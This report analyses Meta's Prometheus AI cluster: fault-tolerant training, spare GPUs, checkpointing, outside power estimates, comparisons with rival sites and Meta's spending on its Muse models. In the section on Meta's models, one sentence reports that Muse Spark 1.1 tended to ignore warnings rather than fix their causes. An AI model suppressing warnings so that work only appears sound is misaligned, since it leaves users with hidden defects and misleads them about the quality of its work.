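Rolling out a fix faster could prevent many interruptions. Suppose a bug causes 12 interruptions a day, and the number falls steadily as more machines get the fix. There would be about 84 more interruptions during a two-week rollout, but only one or two during a six-hour rollout. A fast rollout also helps because the machines in a synchronized job need compatible firmware and drivers.

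But a fast rollout leaves less time to discover that an update is bad. Vashishtha's team first tests each release for several days on separate machines, because some faults appear only after hours of work or when hundreds of chips communicate at full load. The team also installs and removes each release 20 times to make sure it can be safely undone. One update passed all its component tests but made a training benchmark 5 percent slower, because it had lowered the chips' power limit. On 100,000 GPUs, a 5 percent slowdown would reduce output as much as losing 5,000 GPUs.

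The two rollout times may not be directly comparable. Vashishtha's fleet has many zones and regions that must stay running during an update, but Meta controls both the machines and the training job at Prometheus, so it could stop the job at a convenient moment and update everything together. Meta's figure of "hours" may also exclude testing done before the rollout.

A planned update still interrupts training, but it should lose less work than a failure because engineers can save a checkpoint just before stopping. During Llama 3 training, planned interruptions happened slightly less than once a day. An update that prevents several unexpected interruptions is easily worth the stop.

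## How does a training run continue when hardware fails?

Meta keeps eight of the 72 GPUs in each NVLink domain in reserve to replace any that fail. It also trains several copies of the model in parallel, so most of the job can continue while one copy recovers. If the whole job stops, it restarts from a checkpoint. The reserve GPUs make up a ninth of the cluster, and on 20 October 2026 the technology news site The Register criticized Meta for leaving so many idle.

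### What a failure costs

Large training runs depend heavily on fast recovery. At Muse Wonder's interruption rate, a hypothetical job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 28 minutes. If each stop took 10 minutes to restart and lost 2.5 minutes of work, less than 16 of every 28 minutes would go into useful progress, a goodput of about 56 percent.

The 10-minute restart time is realistic because Salpekar and colleagues report that restarting a job on about 98,000 H100s took that long. The 2.5 minutes is the average amount of work lost per failure if the job saves a checkpoint every five minutes. The table shows how other recovery methods would perform on the same job. In replica recovery, only the model replica with the fault restarts.

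| How the job recovers | Goodput |
|---|---|
| Full restart, with no spare GPUs ready | 38% |
| Full restart, with spares | 56% |
| Full restart, with spares and a checkpoint every minute | 63% |
| Replica recovery, with the delays Meta measured | 82% |
| Replica recovery, with the delays Meta expects after two fixes | 87% |

These figures ignore the time the job spends saving checkpoints. They also count only the GPUs in the job and leave out the spares.

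### Restarting the whole job

A full restart on one of Meta's large clusters goes roughly like this:

1. A GPU fails, and the GPUs that need its results wait. When the wait passes a time limit, the communication software reports an error. The limit was several minutes in *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, an earlier Meta paper.
2. Diagnostic software looks for the faulty server, and the job stops.
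3. The scheduler replaces the broken GPU with a spare.
4. All the GPUs set up their connections to one another again. This takes 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.
5. The training software starts, and each GPU loads its part of the last checkpoint. The time for this hardly grows with the size of the job.
6. The job runs its first step, which takes about 200 seconds at full scale. An ordinary step takes 20, but the first one also has to compile code and load data in advance.
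7. The job repeats the steps it had completed since the checkpoint.

Spares shorten only the third stage. Salpekar and colleagues explain that without them, the job returned all its GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requested a new set, which could take five minutes. ServerNews reports that a failure at Prometheus still interrupts training, but that the spares make recovery much faster.

The timings come from single experiments on H100s, and some stages vary a lot from one restart to the next. Meta hasn't published equivalent figures for Prometheus.

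### Why eight of every 72 GPUs wait

At any moment, 64 GPUs in each domain are training and the other eight are "hot" spares, according to ServerNews. Meta adopted this arrangement because one broken GPU could stop training across the whole rack.

A spare has to be in the same domain as the GPU it replaces. Otherwise, the slower network between domains would hold up every GPU that shares a layer with the spare. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler*, a blog post from a company that sells scheduling software, cites a test by the AI company Hugging Face. In that test, training speed fell by 43 percent when the traffic within layers moved from NVLink to InfiniBand.

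With the older eight-GPU servers, Meta could replace the whole server when a GPU failed. Replacing a whole NVLink domain would take 71 working GPUs out of the job along with the broken one.

Eight spare GPUs may cover fewer than eight separate failures, because a technician has to pull out the whole compute tray to repair one GPU. A Catalina tray holds two GPUs, so a domain can lose four trays and still supply 64 GPUs. With four GPUs per tray, as in Nvidia's reference design, it could lose only two trays.

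Sixty-four is also convenient for dividing up a model, because engineers tend to use powers of two. A layer with 64 experts, for example, fits exactly on 64 GPUs. SkyPilot uses this split as an example and reports that communication between the experts can take up to 60 percent of training time on eight-GPU servers. Meta hasn't said it chose 64 for this reason, but some jobs would probably have left eight GPUs in each domain unused anyway.

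### Replica recovery

When one GPU fails in a run of 100,000, a full restart stops them all, even if a spare is ready. Salpekar and colleagues developed Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism, a method that restarts only the affected replica.

The gradient exchange is all that connects the replicas, so it is the only communication that has to change when one drops out. Recovery works as follows:

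1. One replica has a broken GPU, and the gradient exchange stalls. After 60 seconds, the software treats the replica as failed.
2. In each of the other replicas, a lead GPU checks whether every GPU has finished the exchange. If they all have, the replica updates its parameters. Otherwise, its GPUs discard their gradients and repeat the step.
3. The healthy replicas form a new group and continue training.
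4. Meanwhile, the failed replica gets replacement hardware and restarts its own GPUs.
5. At the start of each step, every replica reports the number of the next step it can train. Those with the highest number train that step. The recovering replica copies their state from the end of the previous step.
6. When the step ends, the healthy replicas send their gradients, and the recovering replica sends zeros. All of them apply the same total and start the next step together.

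Suppose a parameter equals 10 in three healthy replicas, which calculate corrections of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The recovering replica copies the 10 and contributes a correction of 0. The corrections total 0.9, so if the software subtracts that total, all four replicas end up with 9.1. The recovering replica did no training in that step, but it has the same result as the others, and they didn't have to wait while it caught up.

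Sometimes one healthy replica finishes the exchange before the failure and another doesn't. The one that finished moves on to the next step, and the other catches up the same way a recovering replica does.

#### Making it fast enough

To rejoin without a delay, the recovering replica has to copy its state within one 20-second step. Each of its GPUs gets the data from a counterpart in a healthy replica, through CPU memory and over a network separate from the one that carries training traffic.

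Nvidia's standard communication software was an obstacle because it needs a complete list of participating GPUs when it starts. Meta wrote its own program to exchange data between replicas. The CPUs control participation, and the GPUs move the data. In tests with 2 to 16 participants, the program's bandwidth ranged from 7 percent below that of Nvidia's software to 3 percent above. It used two of an H100's 132 streaming multiprocessors, while Nvidia's software used four.

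Meta couldn't regularly test the system on 100,000 GPUs, so its engineers simulated a job of that size on CPUs. In the simulation, the replicas took nine seconds, almost half the length of a step, to agree on which of them were healthy. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready.

If the cluster is divided into more, smaller replicas, each failure removes less of it. But every replica has to hold the whole model, so smaller replicas have less memory to spare. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas as a compromise.

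#### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues ran one short test at full scale, on 98,304 H100s in four buildings. They trained a model with several trillion parameters, using 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. While the hardware was working, each GPU performed about 450 trillion operations per second, the same as without replica recovery.

They then shut down one replica. The other 11 stopped for about three minutes and resumed at their normal speed. Of that time, detecting the failure took 60 seconds and repeating the step took about 20. The software that smooths power use added 45 seconds because it reacted to 98,000 GPUs stopping at once, and a bug added another 45. When the failed replica rejoined, one step took about two minutes, 100 seconds longer than usual.

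The measured delays therefore add up to about 4.7 minutes, although the paper gives a total of three, which is roughly what would remain without the bug and the smoother's delay. The engineers had fixed the bug and found a solution for the smoother, but they hadn't yet repeated the test.

The difference affects the paper's main result, which assumes a failure every 18 minutes and 10 minutes to repair a replica. With a three-minute stop, the cluster trains with all 12 replicas for 8 minutes and with 11 for 7 minutes:

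*effective training time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%*

The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, but its result of 80 percent is correct for these assumptions. With the delays Meta measured, the result is about 72 percent. Both are far better than the paper's 44 percent for full restarts, which is too high because it leaves out the work lost since the last checkpoint.

#### The effect on the model

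While a replica is missing, each step uses less training data, which makes the total gradient slightly less reliable. To test whether this matters, Salpekar and colleagues used 256 H100s to train small mixture-of-experts models, with three billion active parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Training two full-size models would have been too expensive.

In the harshest test, they twice removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, all within 11,000 steps. The models' errors fluctuated more while replicas were missing, but by the end the models were about as good as those trained without failures, both at predicting text and on separate sets of coding, reasoning, math and general material. This compares models trained on the same amount of data, so it doesn't count the extra time the failures added.

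The engineers could reduce the fluctuations by lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. The best method they tried was to multiply it by the square root of the share of replicas still working. With 11 of 12 replicas working, this lowers the learning rate by about 4 percent.

The results are encouraging because replicas were missing for 73 percent of the steps in the harshest test, compared with 56 percent of the time in the example with a failure every 18 minutes. However, a real job on 100,000 GPUs would have many short gaps instead of two long ones, and a model hundreds of times larger could respond differently.

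#### Replica recovery at Prometheus

Prometheus almost certainly uses this method or a similar one. ServerNews reports that a failure there affects only one copy of the model, and the others repeat the step and continue. Ahmed Sharif of Meta co-wrote both the replica recovery paper and the October post about the cluster.

Meta's results for Muse Wonder are consistent with this but don't prove it. In the hypothetical 100,000-GPU job, replica recovery gives goodput of 82 to 87 percent, and Meta reports more than 85 percent for Muse Wonder's pre-training. A smaller job could do as well with full restarts. Meta's effective training time on about 32,000 H100s was 95 to 97 percent despite failures. The lower figure for Muse Wonder suggests that its job was considerably larger or its recoveries were slower.

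### Checkpoints

Replica recovery can't help if every replica fails at once, for example in a power cut. The job then needs a copy of its state from outside the GPUs.

A checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the running records that the software uses to adjust them, and each replica's place in the training data. The parameters and records are the same in every replica, so only one replica has to save them. The places in the data differ, but they take up very little space, and Meta's software saves them at every step, so a replica that fails can resume without skipping or repeating any data.

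#### Storage in tiers

ServerNews reports that Prometheus writes checkpoints to a storage system with several tiers but doesn't describe the tiers. Typically, the first tier is the CPUs' memory, the next is flash drives, and the last is long-term storage on other machines. The later tiers are slower but survive more kinds of failure.

Training has to pause only for the first copy, from GPU to CPU memory. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, its full state takes 14 bytes per parameter, and a replica has 1,152 GPUs. Each GPU then has about 12 gigabytes to save. Salpekar and colleagues found that a GPU needs about 60 milliseconds to fetch a gigabyte from CPU memory. At the same speed in the other direction, the copy takes 0.7 seconds, and training can resume while the CPUs send the data to long-term storage. Waiting for that storage to receive the data at one terabyte per second would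 pause training for 14 seconds.

CPU memory is empty after a power cut, so the slower tiers are still essential, especially for the tents with their limited backup power.

Meta has also rebuilt the storage that supplies its AI clusters with training data. *Meta✴ сократила простои ИИ-ускорителей, полностью перестроив своё глобальное хранилище данных* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that GPU computing power was roughly tripling every two years and storage had fallen behind. *'A disk in a planet-scale computer'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the new system cut loading times from hours to minutes, and that Meta is buying more flash drives because idle GPUs cost even more. It is unclear whether the new system also stores checkpoints.

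#### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure, but each one takes time. Let *c* be the length of the pause for each checkpoint, *t* the time between checkpoints, and *M* the average time between interruptions. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so:

*share of time lost = c/t + t/(2M)*

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

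*best interval = √(2cM)*

For the hypothetical job that stops every 28 minutes, the formula gives these results:

| Pause for each checkpoint | Best interval | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 minute | 3% |
| 5 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 8% |
| 30 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 19% |

Shortening the pause reduces the time spent on each checkpoint and lets the job save more often. Vashishtha's hypothetical job, which fails every three hours and saves every 30 minutes, has goodput of about 83 percent. That interval is best only if each checkpoint takes 2.5 minutes. If a checkpoint takes five seconds, the job should save about every 5.5 minutes, and goodput rises to about 89 percent.

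Salpekar and colleagues write that Meta's GPUs normally save to long-term storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. That interval is much longer than the formula gives, but it makes sense with replica recovery, because the healthy replicas already hold the latest state and a job needs the stored copy only after a complete shutdown. With full restarts, a failure every 18 minutes and 10 minutes to recover would leave only eight minutes of training between stops, so the job would almost never reach its next checkpoint.

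### Are tens of thousands of GPUs going to waste?

The Register complained that tens of thousands of GPUs at Prometheus are kept idle in case others fail. ServerNews, retelling the article, says more than 11 percent have failed or are on standby, which is just eight out of 72.

Epoch AI estimates that the site had 471 megawatts for its computers, enough for about 235,000 GPUs at two kilowatts each. If a ninth of those were spares, there would be about 26,000 of them, costing about $1.6 billion at Cleanview's estimate of $60,000 per chip. A million GPUs would include about 111,000 spares. These figures assume that Meta keeps eight spares in every rack, and some of the spares will be broken at any given time.

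#### Does Meta's goodput include the spares?

If Meta's 85 percent goodput for pre-training leaves out the spares, the figure falls to about 76 percent when measured against all installed GPUs. Definitions of goodput differ on whether to count spares. Vashishtha defines it as the useful share of the computing power a company pays for, which would include them. Rabinovitsj's formula for Meta counts only a job's own time, not idle GPUs outside the job. *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* also covers only scheduled time, though it describes the definition of productive time as "open to interpretation."

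Lee and colleagues don't define goodput, but their figures strongly suggest that it excludes spare GPUs. If at most 64 of every 72 GPUs work at once, goodput that includes the spares can't exceed 89 percent, yet Meta reports more than 90 percent for reinforcement learning. That figure must exclude the spares, unless the reinforcement learning jobs used racks without any. Meta presumably calculated the pre-training figure the same way. Measured against all installed GPUs, goodput was probably at least 76 percent in pre-training and 80 percent in reinforcement learning.

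#### The cost of stopping whole racks

Using all 72 GPUs would also leave hardware idle, because one broken tray would keep its whole domain out of the job. The next table compares the two arrangements for Catalina, which has 36 trays per domain, assuming trays fail independently.

| Trays out of service | Installed GPUs in use if jobs need all 72 | Installed GPUs in use if jobs need 64 |
|---|---|---|
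| 0.1% | 96% | 89% |
| 0.33% | 89% | 89% |
| 1% | 70% | 89% |
| 2% | 48% | 89% |

Spares are therefore worthwhile if more than about one tray in 300 is out of service at a time. If hardware causes 78 percent of interruptions, as it did on Meta's H100s, about 0.08 percent of trays would fail each day at Muse Wonder's interruption rate. Spares would then be worthwhile if repairs took more than about four days. At the higher rate of 11 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, they would be worthwhile if repairs took more than about a day and a half.

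Meta hasn't published its repair times. Several days is plausible for diagnosis, new parts and another stress test, so the spares may well be worth keeping. But the calculation somewhat overstates their benefit, because a domain with a broken tray could still run smaller jobs.

The main reason to have eight spares in every domain is to keep the other 64 GPUs useful. Faster recovery alone would not justify so many. In the hypothetical 100,000-GPU job with replica recovery, waiting five more minutes for a replacement after each failure would leave one of the 12 replicas idle for that time and reduce the job's output by only about 1.5 percent. Meta could also get quick replacements by holding a few complete domains in reserve.

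The spares also waste a smaller share of the site's electricity than of its GPUs. If an idle GPU draws 300 watts instead of 1,020, the eight spares in each domain free about 5.8 kilowatts. At a site with a fixed power supply, that could run about 6 percent more racks or give each working GPU another 90 watts. Meta hasn't said whether it does either.

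## How does Prometheus compare with other AI sites, and what has Meta gained from it?

Prometheus is one of the largest AI sites in the world, but it wasn't the first to reach a gigawatt. Outside estimates put its power capacity in early November 2026 at about half that of the two largest sites. Meta trained its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, at Prometheus, and the model scored well below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an independent test. Whether Meta spent its money well depends largely on models it hasn't trained yet and on what else it could have done with the GPUs.

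### How many GPUs fit in a gigawatt?

Meta's 150-megawatt region uses about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, a gigawatt could power about 553,000 GB200s, and a million would need 1.8 gigawatts. Newer GPUs use more power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 58,300 B300s, the GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 system, at a Meta site in Aiken with 129 megawatts for its computers. That is 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, so a million would need 2.2 gigawatts.

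The table compares three generations. An H100-equivalent is Epoch AI's unit of computing capacity, based on how fast an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic.

| GPU | Power per GPU | GPUs per gigawatt | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 kW | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| GB200 | 1.8 kW | 553,000 | 1.4 million |
| B300 | 2.2 kW | 452,000 | 1.1 million |

The power per GPU in the first two rows is derived from the planning figures of Ardestani and colleagues, while the B300's power and the H100-equivalents are derived from Epoch AI's estimates. Later chips should provide more computing power per gigawatt. Epoch AI projects about 2.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt for Hyperion, Meta's next large site. The number of GPUs or gigawatts is therefore a poor measure of a site's capacity unless the chips are known.

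Gigawatt figures for AI sites can measure different things. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, at 1.2 gigawatts for the whole facility, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 824 megawatts for the computers alone. Both figures are capacities, and Epoch AI finds that large AI data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because machines are sometimes idle or under repair.

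GPU counts are just as ambiguous. Nvidia's standard GB200 rack has 36 "superchips", each with two GPUs, and each GPU has two pieces of silicon, so the same rack could count as 36, 72 or 144. Epoch AI projects that Prometheus's computers will have 1,022 megawatts of power in 2028, enough for about 462,000 B300s. Those would contain about 925,000 pieces of silicon and match the computing power of 1.16 million H100s, and Meta could loosely call either number "roughly 1 million GPUs".

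However, Lee and colleagues write that each NVLink domain in Prometheus has 72 GPUs, so they evidently count each package as one GPU. If they count the planned million GPUs the same way, Meta needs about 2.2 gigawatts for B300s. Adding the usual 30 percent for cooling and other overheads brings the whole site to about 2.9 gigawatts.

### One gigawatt or three?

That is close to an estimate from SemiAnalysis. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, July 2026) said the cluster had expanded from about 1 gigawatt to more than 3 "within two years". This could mean that Meta's plans grew over two years or that the site will reach 3 gigawatts in that time. It's also unclear whether the figures cover only the computers' power.

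Roughly half of the 3 gigawatts must have been planned but not yet under construction in July. Kan and colleagues say Meta had slightly less than a gigawatt under construction there, and Epoch AI puts the operating capacity for computers at 368 megawatts.

SemiAnalysis also defines the site more broadly than Epoch AI does. Kan and colleagues count 27 data centers on six campuses. Five campuses are within 6 kilometers of one another, and the sixth is 75 to 80 kilometers away. Epoch AI usually treats buildings as one site only if they are less than 10 kilometers apart, and it leaves out projects that haven't started construction. Its estimate of 1,022 megawatts may therefore be well below what Meta eventually plans to build.

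More power spread over more campuses wouldn't necessarily allow larger training jobs. Kan and colleagues argue that the communication delay between distant campuses forces Meta to train asynchronously, keeping pre-training within one region and spreading reinforcement learning more widely. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, promise synchronous training on a million GPUs.

Delay alone seems unlikely to be much of a problem, because a signal travels 80 kilometers in 0.4 milliseconds, which is easily fast enough for one gradient exchange per step. Bandwidth could be more of a problem, because Kan and colleagues put the capacity of the hub that links the campuses at about 22 petabits per second, or only 22 gigabits per second for each of a million GPUs.

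### How outside estimates work

Meta doesn't publish the power capacity of each building, so Epoch AI infers it from equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the main steps:

1. Analysts identify the cooling units in satellite images and count the units and their fans.
2. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
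3. The analysts multiply this by the number of units and adjust for heat from other equipment. The result is the power available to the computers.
4. They infer the type of chip from the owner's known purchases and the date, then divide the power by the amount each chip needs.

When the analysts know the number of chips, they work in the other direction, which is more reliable. They also check their results against permits and company statements. At a Google site in Omaha, they used the model to estimate the capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts.

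An infrared drone video of Prometheus provided better evidence. On 31 August 2026, turbines with 69 percent of Socrates South's rated capacity were running, and roof vents were bright with heat on four of the six tents (67 percent) that the plant serves. Because the two percentages are so close, those four tents were very likely operating, but this doesn't show how many GPUs were inside or what they were computing.

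Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For its estimate of 471 megawatts at Prometheus, that range is about 340 to 660 megawatts.

A bigger uncertainty is which buildings to include. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it removed five conventional buildings and one tent from Prometheus in April 2026. An industry expert had said that the tent wasn't for AI and that the five buildings weren't the ones where Meta had installed 129,000 H100s. This doesn't rule out a later conversion of the five buildings to GB200s. Lee and colleagues include conventional buildings in the cluster, five of them in the 83,000-GPU region. If those are the five that Epoch AI removed, its estimate is about 150 megawatts too low.

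Finished buildings can also go months without electricity. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May, the most of any known site. By October it had lowered its May estimate to 419,000, because the new tents looked complete but had no power yet. On the revised timeline, Prometheus was probably never the largest known site, since Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, already had about 470,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025.

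In January, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to exceed 1,360 megawatts by late 2026, according to GlobeSt. But by October it was forecasting 676 megawatts for the computers, or about 880 for the whole site, at the end of November.

### Prometheus and its rivals

The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates for early November 2026. Power is the capacity available to computers, excluding cooling.

| Site | Main users | Power | H100-equivalents | Projected power |
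|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 824 MW (complete) |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 471 MW | 536,000 | 1,022 MW in 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 MW | 0 | 2,064 MW at the end of 2029 |

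Prometheus ranks fourth by both power and computing capacity in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The table leaves out Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which was probably also larger than Prometheus. New Carlisle has the most power capacity of the sites listed, but Colossus 2 and Abilene have more computing capacity. Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic with its own Trainium chips, which do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

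A newer but undated list from Epoch AI gives Fairwater Atlanta 636 megawatts and 769,000 H100-equivalents. It also raises Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and Prometheus to 676, which puts Prometheus just ahead of Fairwater Atlanta in power. The Prometheus figure matches Epoch AI's earlier forecast for 30 November if the first two gas plants were running, so it may be the old forecast rather than a new observation.

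Meta uses all of Prometheus itself, while Anthropic uses two of the sites in the table but owns neither. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns Colossus 2. Meta's rivals also have other sites, so the table doesn't rank the companies by total computing capacity.

#### Was Prometheus the first gigawatt cluster?

When Zuckerberg announced Prometheus in July 2025, Converge Digest suggested it could become the first AI cluster to exceed a gigawatt. The title of SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* gives that distinction to xAI's Memphis site instead.

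The evidence suggests that two other sites reached a gigawatt before Prometheus. New Carlisle's computers alone passed that mark on 19 October 2026, when Epoch AI raised its estimate from 910 to 1,037 megawatts. The whole site may have passed it in March, when it apparently already had the 910 megawatts of computers. Adding the 20 percent that Epoch AI normally allows for Amazon's cooling and other overheads brings the total to about 1,090 megawatts. Colossus 2 reached a similar level in June, when Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its computers at 946 megawatts. These estimates are so rough that the order could easily be wrong.

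The whole Prometheus site was at about 610 megawatts at the end of August. It could have passed a gigawatt by the end of November if the estimate of 676 megawatts for its computers is a little too low, but other sites would still have been months ahead. Epoch AI doesn't check whether every building at a site is on one network, so these figures don't show which company first ran a single gigawatt-scale training job.

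### Hyperion

Meta's next flagship site, Hyperion, is in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Its announced price rose from $10 billion in December 2024 to $27 billion in October 2025 and more than $50 billion in July 2026, according to *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* (Stan, 2026). The latest figure excludes the chips, which would reportedly bring the total to $250 billion, according to *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026).

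Meta says Hyperion will eventually provide more than 5 gigawatts, but none of it was operating in late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* reports that three of the nine main buildings were complete by September and their cooling was nearly installed. Epoch AI doesn't expect them to run until the end of 2028, when two large gas plants are due to be ready. Prometheus's tents and dedicated gas plants have drawbacks, but they gave Meta computing capacity sooner. They provided about 100 megawatts for computers by the end of August 2026, and Epoch AI expected them to add about 200 more by the end of November.

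Hyperion should get more computing capacity from each watt than Prometheus. Epoch AI projects that it will have twice as much power and 4.5 times as much computing capacity, presumably because Meta will fill it with newer chips. Newer chips will also make Prometheus's present hardware less valuable.

### What Meta trained there

Meta released Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, in April 2026. Kan and colleagues report that it trailed DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two openly available models released around the same time, on most benchmarks. In July they tried an update, Muse Spark 1.1, and judged it roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on general agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps using software tools. Anthropic had released stronger models by then. Some of SemiAnalysis's engineers noticed that Muse Spark 1.1 tended to ignore warnings instead of fixing their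 causes.

Muse Wonder followed in October. Lee and colleagues call its performance on personal and professional agentic tasks state of the art. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave it 44 on its Intelligence Index (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, November 2026), compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, November 2026). The index covers more than agentic tasks, so Meta's claim could be true of the tests it chose, but 21 points is a large gap for a model that Meta presents as its entry to the frontier.

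The 44 is for the standard version of Muse Wonder. Muse Wonder Full is a different model, and the score doesn't apply to it.

### What Meta is spending

*Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta's capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. The company expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion over the full year. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. The increase in capital spending more than accounts for that drop.

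Profits are harder to interpret. Meta (2026) reported operating income of $13.0 billion, down 37 percent from the third quarter of 2025, after a charge of about $10 billion for a legal settlement over young people's safety. Without the charge, operating income would have risen about 12 percent. Revenue rose 26 percent, so Meta's other costs still grew faster than its sales.

Prometheus accounts for only part of this. Epoch AI estimates that the site had cost $17.8 billion by the end of August, including buildings and hardware, and will have cost $38.7 billion by 2028. The $17.8 billion, spent over several years, is about an eighth of what Meta expects to invest in 2026 alone. Epoch AI calculates these totals by multiplying the site's power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, so they don't reflect the prices Meta paid or any savings from using tents.

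#### Could Meta rent out the GPUs?

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell spare AI computing capacity. The plans could still change (The News International, *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power*, 2026), but Meta's shares rose more than 10 percent. Zuckerberg soon confirmed that the company was exploring the idea (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). It is not established that Meta has sold any capacity at Prometheus.

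The 471 megawatts at Prometheus could earn about $24 billion a year, more than the site's estimated cost, at the prices in SpaceX's recent deals. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026), in *Meta Compute*, estimate that those deals would bring in $50 billion a year per gigawatt. But they also say SpaceX charges three to four times as much as its competitors, partly because customers can cancel at 90 days' notice. At a quarter of the price, Prometheus would earn about $6 billion a year.

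Both figures are before electricity and other running costs, and prices would probably fall if Meta put so much capacity on the market at once. Still, the figures give a rough idea of the income Meta gives up by using the cluster for Muse.

### Has the spending paid off?

When Meta released its third-quarter results, Zuckerberg said, "Our investments are paying off." MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reports that the number of ads shown, their prices and total ad revenue all rose. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues credit much of Meta's faster growth in recent years to GPUs that run larger recommendation models, which choose posts and ads more effectively.

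This is good evidence for Meta's AI spending in general, but it provides little evidence about Prometheus. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues distinguish the GPUs that earn these returns from those of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group that develops Muse. Meta hasn't published how much revenue Muse earns or how much it improves the company's other products.

A better argument for Prometheus is the speed of Meta's recovery. After Llama 4 failed in 2025, Meta rebuilt its AI organization and released a much stronger model about a year and a half later. Kan and colleagues think this rate of improvement matters more than Meta's current position. They expected Meta to match OpenAI and Anthropic no earlier than the end of 2026, even if everything went well. Prometheus also gives Meta some protection, because Meta could rent out the GPUs if its own models disappoint.

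Meta's models are one reason to doubt that the investment is paying off. In July, Kan and colleagues were optimistic about Meta's prospects but had no plans to move any of their own work to Muse Spark 1.1. Muse Wonder's score in November suggests that Meta was still well behind. Meta's free cash flow is negative, and Gerut cites an S&P Global analyst who says investors want more clarity about how the spending will benefit them. Renting out computing capacity also offers Meta less protection over time, since today's GPUs will be worth less once newer ones are widely available.

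The 21-point gap can't show how much Prometheus has helped Meta. Kan and colleagues name data, talent and computing power as the three ingredients of a frontier model, and Meta was changing all three at once. It hired researchers from rival laboratories and assigned about 3,000 engineers to create tasks for reinforcement learning. If Muse Wonder is weak because of poor training data, a smaller cluster would only have made it worse. If it is better than Muse Spark because of better data, less of the improvement is due to Prometheus.

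Meta also hasn't published how much computation it used to train Muse Wonder. Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus had only 368 megawatts between January and August 2026, far less than New Carlisle had from March, so a lower score is not surprising. Later Muse models will be a fairer test of the cluster because Meta can train them on more GPUs.

A benchmark score has no fixed dollar value. A model that ranks below Claude could be worth billions of dollars a year to Meta if it makes the company's apps more useful to billions of people, or saves Meta from paying another company for a model. Meta could also lose money on a top-ranked model if few people pay for it. To judge the investment, Meta would have to compare the additional profit from Muse with what it could have earned by renting out the same GPUs.
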